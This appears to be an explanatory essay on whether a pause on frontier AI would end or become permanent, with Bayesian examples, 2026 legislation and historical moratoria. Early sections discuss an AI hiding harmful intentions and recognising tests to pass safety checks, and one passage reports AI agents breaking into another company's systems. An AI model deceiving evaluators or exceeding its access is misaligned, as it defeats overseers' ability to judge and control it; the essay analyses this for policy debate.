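Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that nobody could meet a strict exit condition soon. He knew of no method for proving that a new AI system is safe. Many pause advocates worry most that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps centuries, without an extraordinary advance in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

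Safety is hard to show because good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. An AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while people can still shut it down. A safe AI would behave well too, so both might pass the same tests.

#### Example

Suppose a new AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that safe systems pass a certain test 95% of the time. If dangerous systems pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the new AI is safe from 50% to 95%. But if dangerous systems hide their intentions and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. Even ten passes would raise it only to 63%, assuming the tests were independent. If researchers could examine the AI's internal workings, and only 10% of dangerous systems escaped detection, a single pass would raise the probability to about 90%.

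A test that an AI could not fake would therefore do far more to end a pause than further testing of the same kind. Barnett's objection is strong against a condition that relies on behaviour alone, but weaker if interpretability or some other method produces evidence that a deceptive AI cannot control. He allowed for that possibility.

Barnett did not think deception was likely. He saw no strong reason to expect an AI's motives to go wrong in new situations if its other abilities carried over well. But he objected that people who do fear deception have chosen a condition for ending the pause that, on their own view of the danger, may be almost impossible to meet. They can consistently reply that nobody should build a system that nobody can check, but they then have to accept that the pause may never end.

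The condition could be met without proof of safety. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe. He would accept a risk that is very low but not zero, as people do with most other things. A government might set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe and ask several independent groups to estimate the risk from a proposed system. This standard would be easier to meet than proof, but the estimates would be hard to check because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they cause disasters.

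One reader told Barnett that decades of waiting would be worthwhile if they gave even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. But 80% confidence still leaves a one-in-five chance of being wrong, twice the risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. A safety condition that can be met may therefore be too weak for the people who most want the pause.

### Approving systems one at a time

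David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the 2023 debate, wrote in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium means little until somebody specifies what it includes and how it would work. He proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for medicines, with a faster route for small systems. This would avoid the need for a single judgement about all advanced AI.

In reply to Barnett, Manheim wrote that experts might conclude during a pause that people can use AI safely in particular situations. Governments could then permit those forms of AI and keep the restrictions on the rest. He compared this to banning nuclear weapons tests while allowing laboratory work that helps engineers build better power plants. The MIRI draft similarly exempts self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

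This would let people have some of the benefits of AI before alignment is fully solved. It could also reduce the jump at the end of a pause, because governments would never remove every limit at once. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, apparently Manheim, accepts that stopping and then removing all limits would make very rapid progress more likely, but says nobody is proposing that.

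The approach works best for systems with a narrow purpose. If software only reads medical scans, a regulator can test it on thousands of them, and it has little opportunity to do anything else. A general-purpose AI that can plan, write programs and persuade people has far more ways to cause harm, and it might recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. Approving such systems one at a time would face the problem of hidden intentions that Barnett described. Regulators might approve only narrow systems, while the pause on frontier AI continued.

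Manheim wanted oversight to continue "forever" for any type of system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". He argued that even after researchers learn to align AI, somebody could still build an unaligned system or remove the safety features from a published one. His moratorium would therefore become permanent regulation, and a developer who got approval for one system would have to apply again for the next.

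Barnett said he had no objection to permanent rules that keep dangerous AI from being built, if people knew how to write them. But he objected to calling such rules a pause, because a moratorium ordinarily means not building a technology until the moratorium ends. Barnett and Manheim also disagreed about timing. Barnett expected safety research to advance alongside more capable AI, and was not surprised that nobody could yet build safe superhuman systems when nobody could build superhuman systems at all. He was sympathetic to requiring licences to deploy powerful systems. Manheim wanted to stop developers immediately from training larger and more dangerous models.

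If only deployment requires a licence, a developer can train a powerful system and then test it, which gives the regulator much better evidence than a prediction made before training. But Scher and colleagues argued that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once it exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Requiring approval before training gives more protection against that danger, but the regulator then has to decide when the least evidence is available.

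## The case that a temporary pause would become a lasting one

A pause could outlast its purpose even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that governments might end up with one by extending a short pause, or by tightening the rules until no developer could satisfy them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Bostrom described how leaders who fully intend to resume development might keep putting off the restart.

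### Barnett's three routes

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause, in his strict sense of a delay of more than ten years with no predictable end, at between 10% and 50%. He thought it could come about in three ways:

- Governments write a ban into law from the start, because people fear AI as they now fear human cloning.
- Governments adopt a short pause and keep extending it.
- Governments leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that the rules amount to a ban.

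Barnett's estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. It combines the chance that governments impose serious restrictions at all with the chance that those restrictions last. If the first chance were 30%, the second would have to be one in three to reach the bottom of his range, and even 100% would not reach the top. Barnett gave no separate figure for the second chance, which is the one that applies to a pause already in force. He also did not find it particularly plausible that a pause would prevent advanced AI for ever.

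Extending a pause repeatedly is harder than it sounds. Suppose a legislature adopts a six-month pause and votes on an extension every six months. For the pause to last ten years, the legislature has to approve 19 extensions in a row. If each vote independently has an 80% chance of success, the pause has about a 1% chance of lasting that long. To give it an even chance, each vote would need about a 96% chance of success.

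But real votes aren't independent. A majority that extends a pause because nobody can show that larger models are safe will probably have the same reason six months later. Barnett expected extension to be the default for this reason. He also expected the pause to gain new supporters, such as people afraid of losing their jobs and people who prefer things as they are. The pause could then keep its majority even after worries about safety had faded. The legislature could also remove the end date, and supporters would then no longer need to win votes to extend the pause. Barnett's example was Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

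Strict regulation can have the same effect without any further vote in the legislature. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs called for a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that good safeguards would give businesses the confidence to use it. But regulators get more blame for approving something dangerous than for refusing something safe, so a cautious one might keep frontier training on hold for years. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, so a later minister could counter this caution by accepting more.

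### Why the restart might keep slipping

People often weigh immediate drawbacks much more heavily than later ones. Bostrom compared this to someone who resolves to go swimming but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A government might plan to allow superintelligence in two years and then, when the date arrives, decide to wait a little longer.

This could repeat if, for example, ministers count anything in the future at half its value. Suppose allowing superintelligence brings 8 units of harm on the day, in danger and public alarm, and 10 units of benefit a year later. A year in advance, both lie in the future, so the ministers weigh 4 units of harm against 5 of benefit and set a date. On the day, the harm counts in full but the benefit is still halved, so they weigh 8 against 5 and postpone for a year. The next year they face the same comparison and postpone again.

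Postponement can also continue when everyone is consistent, if the people in charge change. According to Bostrom, old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they may not live to benefit from a later one. If decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades. By the end of that wait, a new group with its own reasons to wait may have replaced them.

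#### Example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence is 40% today and halves every ten years. Fifty-year-olds would accept a 5% risk and seventy-year-olds 10%. Today's fifty-year-old leaders expect to launch in twenty years, when they will be seventy and the risk will be 10%. But by then another group of fifty-year-olds is in charge, and they wait ten more years for the risk to fall to 5%.

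The change of leaders delays this launch but doesn't prevent it, because the risk keeps falling. If safety research stalled when the risk was 8%, the seventy-year-olds would want to launch, but no group of fifty-year-olds ever would. This mechanism can make a pause permanent only if safety research stalls at a level of risk that the people in charge won't accept.

Bostrom presented both mechanisms as theoretical possibilities and thought competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worried more about cases with little competition, where one developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing. The MIRI draft agreement would create such a body, since its Executive Council could keep the prohibition in place for as long as either the United States or China wanted.

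### Three forms of pause

Bostrom also compared three forms of pause, which differ in how likely they are to become permanent.

| Form of pause | What would end it | Risk of permanence, on Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer stops and uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Lowest |
| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Higher, especially after a mass campaign against AI |
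| Governments agree on an international prohibition | The members lift it, or the agreement collapses | Highest, if enforcement is tight |

A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work before it loses its lead. The competitor that catches up might agree to pause too, but the pause becomes harder to maintain as more companies reach the same level. This kind of pause is therefore self-limiting. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that the leader's advantage was only a few months.

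He thought the way a government moratorium came about would affect how easily it could be lifted. If officials adopt it as a technical measure, they can lift it when the technical problem is solved. If it follows a mass political campaign, the campaign may have stigmatised the idea of superintelligence, and a politician who proposes to resume development might look reckless whatever the evidence. Advocates of a temporary pause may need a mass campaign to overcome the AI industry's opposition, but the same campaign could make the pause hard to end.

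An international prohibition removes the competition that would otherwise pressure governments to resume. Voters also can't see what other countries gain from more advanced AI, as they could if only their own country paused. Barnett suggested that over centuries people might come to see technological standstill as natural and desirable. Bostrom saw less danger in a limited agreement, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

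### Why laws outlast their support

When legislators can't agree, the existing law stays in place, so a pause with no end date would continue. This is more likely when more people can block a change.

In the United States Senate, 60 of the 100 members have to agree before most bills can come to a final vote. Suppose 60 senators support a pause with no end date, and it becomes law. If support later falls to 41, the 59 opponents still can't force a vote on repeal. If the pause has an end date, the same rule lets 41 opponents block an extension. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law, so a British pause would be less secure.

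A restriction also creates groups that benefit from it. For a pause, these might include workers whose jobs more capable AI would threaten, officials who enforce the rules, and companies whose approved models face no new competitors. Many of the people who lose from the pause would never know it, such as patients who can't campaign for a drug because nobody has discovered it. Some of the pause's strongest opponents may also move into other fields.

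#### Evidence from close referendums

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policies last by studying more than 800 US state policies put to referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between the measures that passed and those that failed should mostly be due to the result itself.

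After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first few years or decades, but after that the gap hardly narrowed. Passing a policy therefore raised its chance of being in force a century later by about 40 percentage points.

The 80% figure is more relevant to a pause that already exists. It corresponds to a constant chance of ending of about 0.2% per year. Ordinary state policies have therefore been roughly as durable as a pause would need to be to have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years.

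Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built up their own support over time. That counts against the idea that groups who benefit from a restriction keep it in place. His data fit the simpler explanation that voters and politicians pay attention to a policy around the time of the vote and then move on. Many policies stay in force, or stay off the books, for reasons that have little to do with what voters currently want.

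He found similar patterns in state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums outside the United States, though the samples for the last two were smaller. When a proposal failed in Congress, a weaker version often passed later. None of this evidence directly covers international agreements, the form of pause that Bostrom thought most likely to become permanent.

### The campaign for a ban in 2025 and 2026

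Barnett predicted in 2023 that calls for AI regulation would become more common and more demanding as AI improved, and so far he has been right. In March 2023 the main demand was a pause of at least six months. By February 2026, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer and former minister Hunt was urging Britain to lead the way to an international moratorium. Hunt endorsed the two conditions of the October 2025 statement, scientific consensus and public support, and gave no end date.

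Two proposals for legislation followed in September.

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Under ControlAI's draft of the bill, individuals who develop superintelligence would face up to life in prison, and companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Developers could not argue in their defence that they had meant to produce benefits.

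The draft bill combines an explicit ban with rules that could become stricter over time. It lists four "precursor skills" that suggest an AI system is approaching superintelligence: cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence. Ministers could add skills to the list with Parliament's approval. General-purpose models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so the bill might restrict much ordinary frontier development as well as superintelligence.

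Courts would also have to order the destruction of models and equipment used in an offence, unless they were needed as evidence, so anyone who resumed the work later would have less to build on. But ministers would have to reassess the precautions required of AI developers at least every six months and explain why the precautions were no stricter than the danger justified. Developers could use each reassessment to argue for looser rules, though it would not cover the ban itself.

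Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Sobel counted over 125 parliamentarians in a coalition that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI, a looser demand than a ban. The coalition's parliamentarians are still fewer than a tenth of the two Houses.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. On the day it was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which an individual MP proposes without the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.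 The second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general principles, was due on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

The government has since become more worried about AI but has not adopted the ban. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four principles he proposed, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Frontier development could continue under these principles.

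Under the American bill from Sanders and Casar, a new department would have to make safety rules. Opponents of AI could prolong the temporary pause by obstructing the department's funding or appointments. A president who favoured AI could end the pause quickly by having the department issue weak rules. If the department issued very strict rules instead, the pause would formally end but most of its effect would remain, so the bill could lead from Barnett's second route to his third.

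In September, the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* described the bill as unlikely to pass, because the Republican majority in Congress was not expected to support legislation that conflicted with the White House's plans for AI. Sanders still plans to revive the bill in January 2027. The American and British bills would both require their governments to seek a worldwide treaty against superintelligence. If they secured one, the two national bans would become the kind of international prohibition that Bostrom thought hardest to end.

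Other governments have so far agreed only on principles. Aguirre (2026) reported in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration in September that AI must remain under human control. A government could sign this declaration and still allow developers to train larger models.

### Whether support would survive the costs

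The campaign makes it more likely that governments will start a pause, but it is much weaker evidence of how long they would keep one. The Future of Life Institute's poll found majority support for waiting until superintelligence is safe, but the wording of that position left out the drawbacks of waiting. To learn whether support would last, a pollster could ask each year whether people would keep the ban if it delayed new medicines by ten years, or if China were about to break it.

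Much of the recent support also followed alarming events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Miotti pointed out that more than 70 parliamentarians called for a ban within three days of Coxon's warning. Support that grows this fast could fade just as fast, particularly if a pause worked and no new incidents kept people worried.

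On Freitas-Groff's evidence, a pause probably won't become law if people lose interest before it passes, but if they lose interest afterwards, they may never repeal it.

It's uncertain whether people would lose interest in an AI pause. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent when they had received more news coverage before the vote or directly affected more people. A pause on frontier AI would get heavy coverage and directly affect many people. AI might drop out of the news if companies stopped releasing more powerful models, but those companies and any country outside the pause would have every reason to keep it there.

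#### The reward for repeal

Unlike most state laws, a long pause would also become more expensive each year, as the gap widened between the AI people had and the AI they could have had. Freitas-Groff found that policies with a larger projected effect on state budgets lasted about as long as others, which suggests that moderate costs don't lead to repeal. But state budgets are a poor guide to the sums involved in AI. The British committee's estimate of £400 billion covers the use of AI in general, and existing models could provide some of that, but even a tenth of the total would be £40 billion in one medium-sized economy.

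Suppose a pause starts out as durable as the policies in Freitas-Groff's study, with a 0.2% chance of ending each year, but growing costs double that chance every five years. The pause would have an 86% chance of lasting twenty years but only a 6% chance of lasting forty. The doubling rate is invented, but the example shows that a pause can look secure for two decades and still be unlikely to last forever.

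State laws also rarely face anything like the international competition in AI. If Britain alone banned superintelligence, the ban might stay in force for decades, but American and Chinese companies could keep developing it. The ban would not be an indefinite pause in Barnett's sense, because it would hardly delay the technology. A worldwide ban would delay it far more and face less competition, but governments are much further from adopting one.

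The persistence of laws is therefore better evidence that a national ban would remain law than that the world would stop building frontier AI forever. It also makes the first version of a law especially important, because legislators who leave out an end date and plan to add one later may never do so.

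## How long past moratoria on technologies have lasted

Past moratoria by governments and scientists are a closer guide than state laws to how long governments would hold back a technology. If restrictions become harder to lift over time, a moratorium that survives its first few years should rarely end. But moratoria should last at first and end later if pressure to resume builds up.

The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing. A treaty banned such tests in 1963. Barnett listed the moratorium among the halts that became lasting bans because of this treaty, but the moratorium had already ended by then.

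### Recombinant DNA

In a July 1974 letter, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. They set no end date, but asked researchers to wait until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new organisms from spreading.

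Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safeguards that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976, just under two years after the letter. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

The guidelines met the half of the exit condition that called for containing the hazard, though nobody had shown that the experiments were harmless. NIH loosened the guidelines over the following years as researchers gained experience.

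A scientist who broke the moratorium might have published first, but publishing would have revealed the breach. The people who called for the pause also wanted to do the experiments, so they had a strong reason to find a way to end it.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other infectious agents in ways that can make them more dangerous, often to learn how they might evolve. Scientists or governments have paused parts of it three times since 2012.

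The first pause was voluntary. In January 2012, about 40 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They resumed after a year, once several governments had settled their safety rules.

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The decision followed safety incidents at federal laboratories, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. The science journalist Burki reported that the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on the research. In December 2017 the government adopted a framework for deciding which experiments to fund, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*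 (2017) ended the pause after three years and two months. NIH had already made exceptions for 10 of the 21 projects it first stopped, according to its director, Francis Collins.

A third pause began in May 2025, when an executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices, from May and June 2025, that the agency used to carry out the order. Under the order, officials had 120 days to produce a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

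The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that, for example, makes an agent easier to transmit or resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. The prohibition has no end date. Research that only might have such a result can get funding if an independent body first finds that it falls outside the policy's definition. The 2025 funding suspension continues until agencies have set up the review system and issued their own guidance, which is due within 180 days.

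CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that officials planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026. It also quoted the American Society for Microbiology, which objected that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

The dispute behind the 2014 pause therefore outlasted it. Governments can also lift a restriction and later bring back a stricter one, which neither prediction allows for. None of the American measures stopped the research worldwide. They controlled federal money, and according to the 2026 policy, the government would need new legislation to stop all privately funded work.

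### Supersonic flight over land

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight in the United States, it expected that the ban might end. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal, describes the agency's reasoning in 1973. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, the thunder-like noise an aircraft makes when it flies faster than sound, so the agency banned the speed itself. It also noted that future aircraft might be able to fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

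There was little industry to oppose the 1973 US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the physicist William Shurcliff campaigned against the American supersonic airliner until Congress cut off its funding in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde flew at supersonic speeds only over the ocean and retired in 2003.

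The FAA reconsidered its noise rules several times. It asked for information in 1986, proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. The FAA published a proposal about a year later. The ban is close to ending after 53 years, but in August 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that it still applied to any flight without special authorisation.

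Under the FAA's proposal, an aircraft could fly faster than sound if the pressure of its boom on the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Popular Science pointed out that the FAA made the proposal before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new technology, and the agency still hasn't established how loud a boom people would accept. The FAA can end the restriction because engineers have found a way to contain the harm, as also happened with recombinant DNA.

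Supersonic airliners burn a lot of fuel and cost a lot to run, so airlines might have bought few of them even without the ban. The ban therefore may not have delayed supersonic travel by half a century. Breaking it also offered little reward, and everyone under the flight path would have heard the sonic boom.

### Germany's nuclear moratorium

In March 2011, four days after the Fukushima accident in Japan began, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. On 30 June parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed on 15 April 2023.

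This was Barnett's main example of a temporary pause that became entrenched, and the new law did make the closures harder to reverse. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the original order to shut the Biblis power station had been unlawful. But the 2011 law had already withdrawn the station's right to operate, so the operator could seek compensation but not restart the reactors.

The German case is weaker evidence that the pause itself changed people's minds, because parliament had already adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government gave reactors an average of twelve extra years in late 2010. The moratorium suspended that extension a few months later, and the 2011 law returned Germany to roughly its earlier course.

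The ban faced a harder test in the energy crisis of 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries and electricity prices soared. Keeping the reactors open was worth more than at any time since 2011, but the German government kept the last three running for only three and a half extra months. By then it had fewer options, because the operators had spent a decade preparing to close and had not ordered new fuel. Nobody could have broken the ban secretly, since the authorities would notice a nuclear power station supplying the grid.

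### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. The decision also required the Commission to assess the effects of the zero limits by 1990 and to consider setting other limits.

The scientists took longer than planned to produce a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. The Commission has never used the method to allow commercial whaling. Any new limit needs three quarters of the votes, and countries opposed to whaling hold far more than the quarter needed to block one. In 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to resume some commercial whaling. The review clause required members only to consider a change, so the zero limit stays in place whenever they disagree.

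Several countries have resumed commercial whaling despite the moratorium. Norway used its right under the treaty to object, and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it resume. Japan at first hunted under an exemption for scientific research, then left the Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. In recent years the three countries have together killed up to about a thousand whales a year, compared with more than 60,000 a year killed worldwide in the early 1960s.

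The moratorium survived these departures. Demand for whale meat is small, and a country that doesn't want to hunt whales loses no wealth or security when Norway does. But breaches at sea can be hard to detect. Between 1948 and 1973, under earlier catch limits, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales they never reported.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within days, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. His bioethics commission recommended a national ban that would expire after three to five years, but Congress never passed one. A Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 1998 prohibits human cloning with no end date, and Britain passed its own ban in 2001. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human being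 has been born.

Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing outright. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015, the US Congress added a clause to an annual spending law that barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. The clause lasts only a year at a time, but Congress has kept renewing it since.

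A stand-alone pause might fail at any renewal vote. This clause is harder to end because it is a few lines in a spending law that Congress has to pass to keep departments running, and it stays in unless opponents get it taken out. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, but the full committee put it back within two weeks. A short AI pause attached to a spending law could last for many years in the same way.

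The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke these restrictions in 2018 by editing embryos that became twin girls. The authorities learnt of the experiment only after the birth, and he announced it himself. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists did not rush to follow him. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium, initially for perhaps five years, and in 2025 three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

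Breaking the moratorium on human cloning or heritable gene editing would bring only modest benefits. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead of edited, which gives them most of the benefit without the unknown risks. The benefits of editing could grow if it became safe enough to produce traits that many parents want.

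### Explosive nuclear testing

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, after which the government could have carried out a limited number of tests. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force, but the moratorium has lasted 34 years.

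Since 1994, American weapons scientists have checked the arsenal with supercomputer models and other advanced tools instead of nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. The United States has also carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so it has less to learn from another one than its rivals do. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

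The halt in nuclear testing is now under more pressure than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 Trump ordered the resumption of tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior US official, said the United States was ready to match alleged secret low-yield tests by China and Russia. He claimed that data from 22 June 2020 showed a Chinese explosion of magnitude 2.75 (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China denied it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence, and the treaty's monitoring organisation detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

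But the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said its monitors can detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Another American official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators in March that China's tests were "in the hundreds of tons". If he is right, some would be too small for the monitors to confirm or rule out.

DiNanno also said that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. In September the NNSA, the agency responsible for the American arsenal, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield explosions (NNSA, 2026). This was not a nuclear test. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted afterwards that Washington still had not made clear whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests.

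American officials have treated disputed evidence that others were cheating as a reason to do the same, so a pause can come under pressure even when no one has proven a breach.

### What separates the short pauses from the long ones

| Moratorium | Length first announced | Actual length | What ended or kept it | Reward for breaking it | Visibility of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists assessed or contained the hazards | 2 years | Ended by NIH guidelines | Scientific priority | Low before publication |
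| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Ended when several governments settled safety rules | Scientific priority | Low before publication |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Ended by new funding rules | Research results | High for funders, low for privately funded work |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Until a new policy | In force in 2026 | New policy prohibits the funding | Research results | High for funders, low for privately funded work |
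| Supersonic flight over land, 1973 | No end date | 53 years so far | No agreed safe level of boom; repeal now proposed | Small | Very high |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | 3 months | Became a permanent phase-out | Law of 2011 | Moderate, higher in 2022 | Very high |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Review by 1990 | 40 years so far | Change needs three quarters of votes | Small | Moderate |
| Human cloning, 1998 treaty | No end date | 28 years so far | Treaty, national laws and public opposition | Small | Low before a birth |
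| Heritable genome editing, US clause of 2015 | 1 year at a time | About 11 years so far | Renewal within spending laws | Small, but could grow | Low before a birth |
| American nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months | 34 years so far | Extensions, computer models and fear of rivals' tests | Small for the United States | High for large tests, low for small ones |

The announced length of a moratorium was a poor predictor of how long it lasted. Some of the longest were announced for three months, nine months or one year at a time, while the recombinant DNA moratorium had no end date and was over in two years. This evidence suggests that legislators who write a short term into an AI pause could not rely on it ending on schedule.

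How easily violations can be hidden doesn't distinguish the moratoria that lasted from those that didn't, either. The restrictions on reactors and cloning have both lasted, although a reactor would be impossible to hide and a cloning experiment fairly easy.

The condition for ending a moratorium better explains how long it lasted. The three pauses that ended did so when officials or scientists agreed on rules for doing the work safely, which was an achievable task. In the whaling case, the scientists finished their task, but the moratorium stayed in place because a large majority still had to vote to allow hunting. The ban on supersonic flight lasted for decades while the FAA had no acceptable level of sonic boom to write into a rule.

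It also matters whether the people who want a pause to end have a say in ending it. Biologists wanted to resume their experiments, and they helped write the rules that let them. Whalers and reactor operators also wanted to resume, but the decision belonged to governments that had come to oppose their work.

A pause on frontier AI could resemble either the moratoria that ended within a few years or those that lasted for decades. Like the biologists, AI developers are rich, numerous and close to the officials who would write the rules. The temporary part of the American bill would end with new safety rules, much as the 2014 funding pause did. The two conditions in the October 2025 superintelligence statement are closer to those that have kept whaling and supersonic flight restricted for decades.

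### Did the pauses become harder to end?

At first sight, the ten cases support entrenchment, the idea that moratoria become less likely to end the longer they last. Three ended within their first four years. Across all ten cases, those early years add up to about 32 years in force, so the annual chance of ending was roughly 9%. The six moratoria that lasted beyond four years have since been in force for about 157 more years combined, and none has ended, although the supersonic ban may soon.

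The same pattern could appear even if no pause became harder to lift over time. If some pauses are easy to end from the start and others are difficult, the easy ones end early, leaving the difficult ones.

#### Example

Suppose half of all pauses have a 30% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year the average chance is 15.5%. After ten years nearly all the surviving pauses are from the 1% group, and the average has fallen to about 2%. This drop occurs only because most pauses in the 30% group have ended, but an observer might conclude that pauses become entrenched over time.

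A pause becomes entrenched when something makes it harder to end as it goes on. Germany's nuclear operators ran down their fuel and prepared to close their plants, and American weapons scientists built a system that made nuclear tests less necessary. Both are examples of entrenchment, but in Germany the political majority for closure existed before the moratorium. Changing the whaling moratorium required a three-quarters majority in 1986, as it does now, so the voting requirement did not make it harder to end over time.

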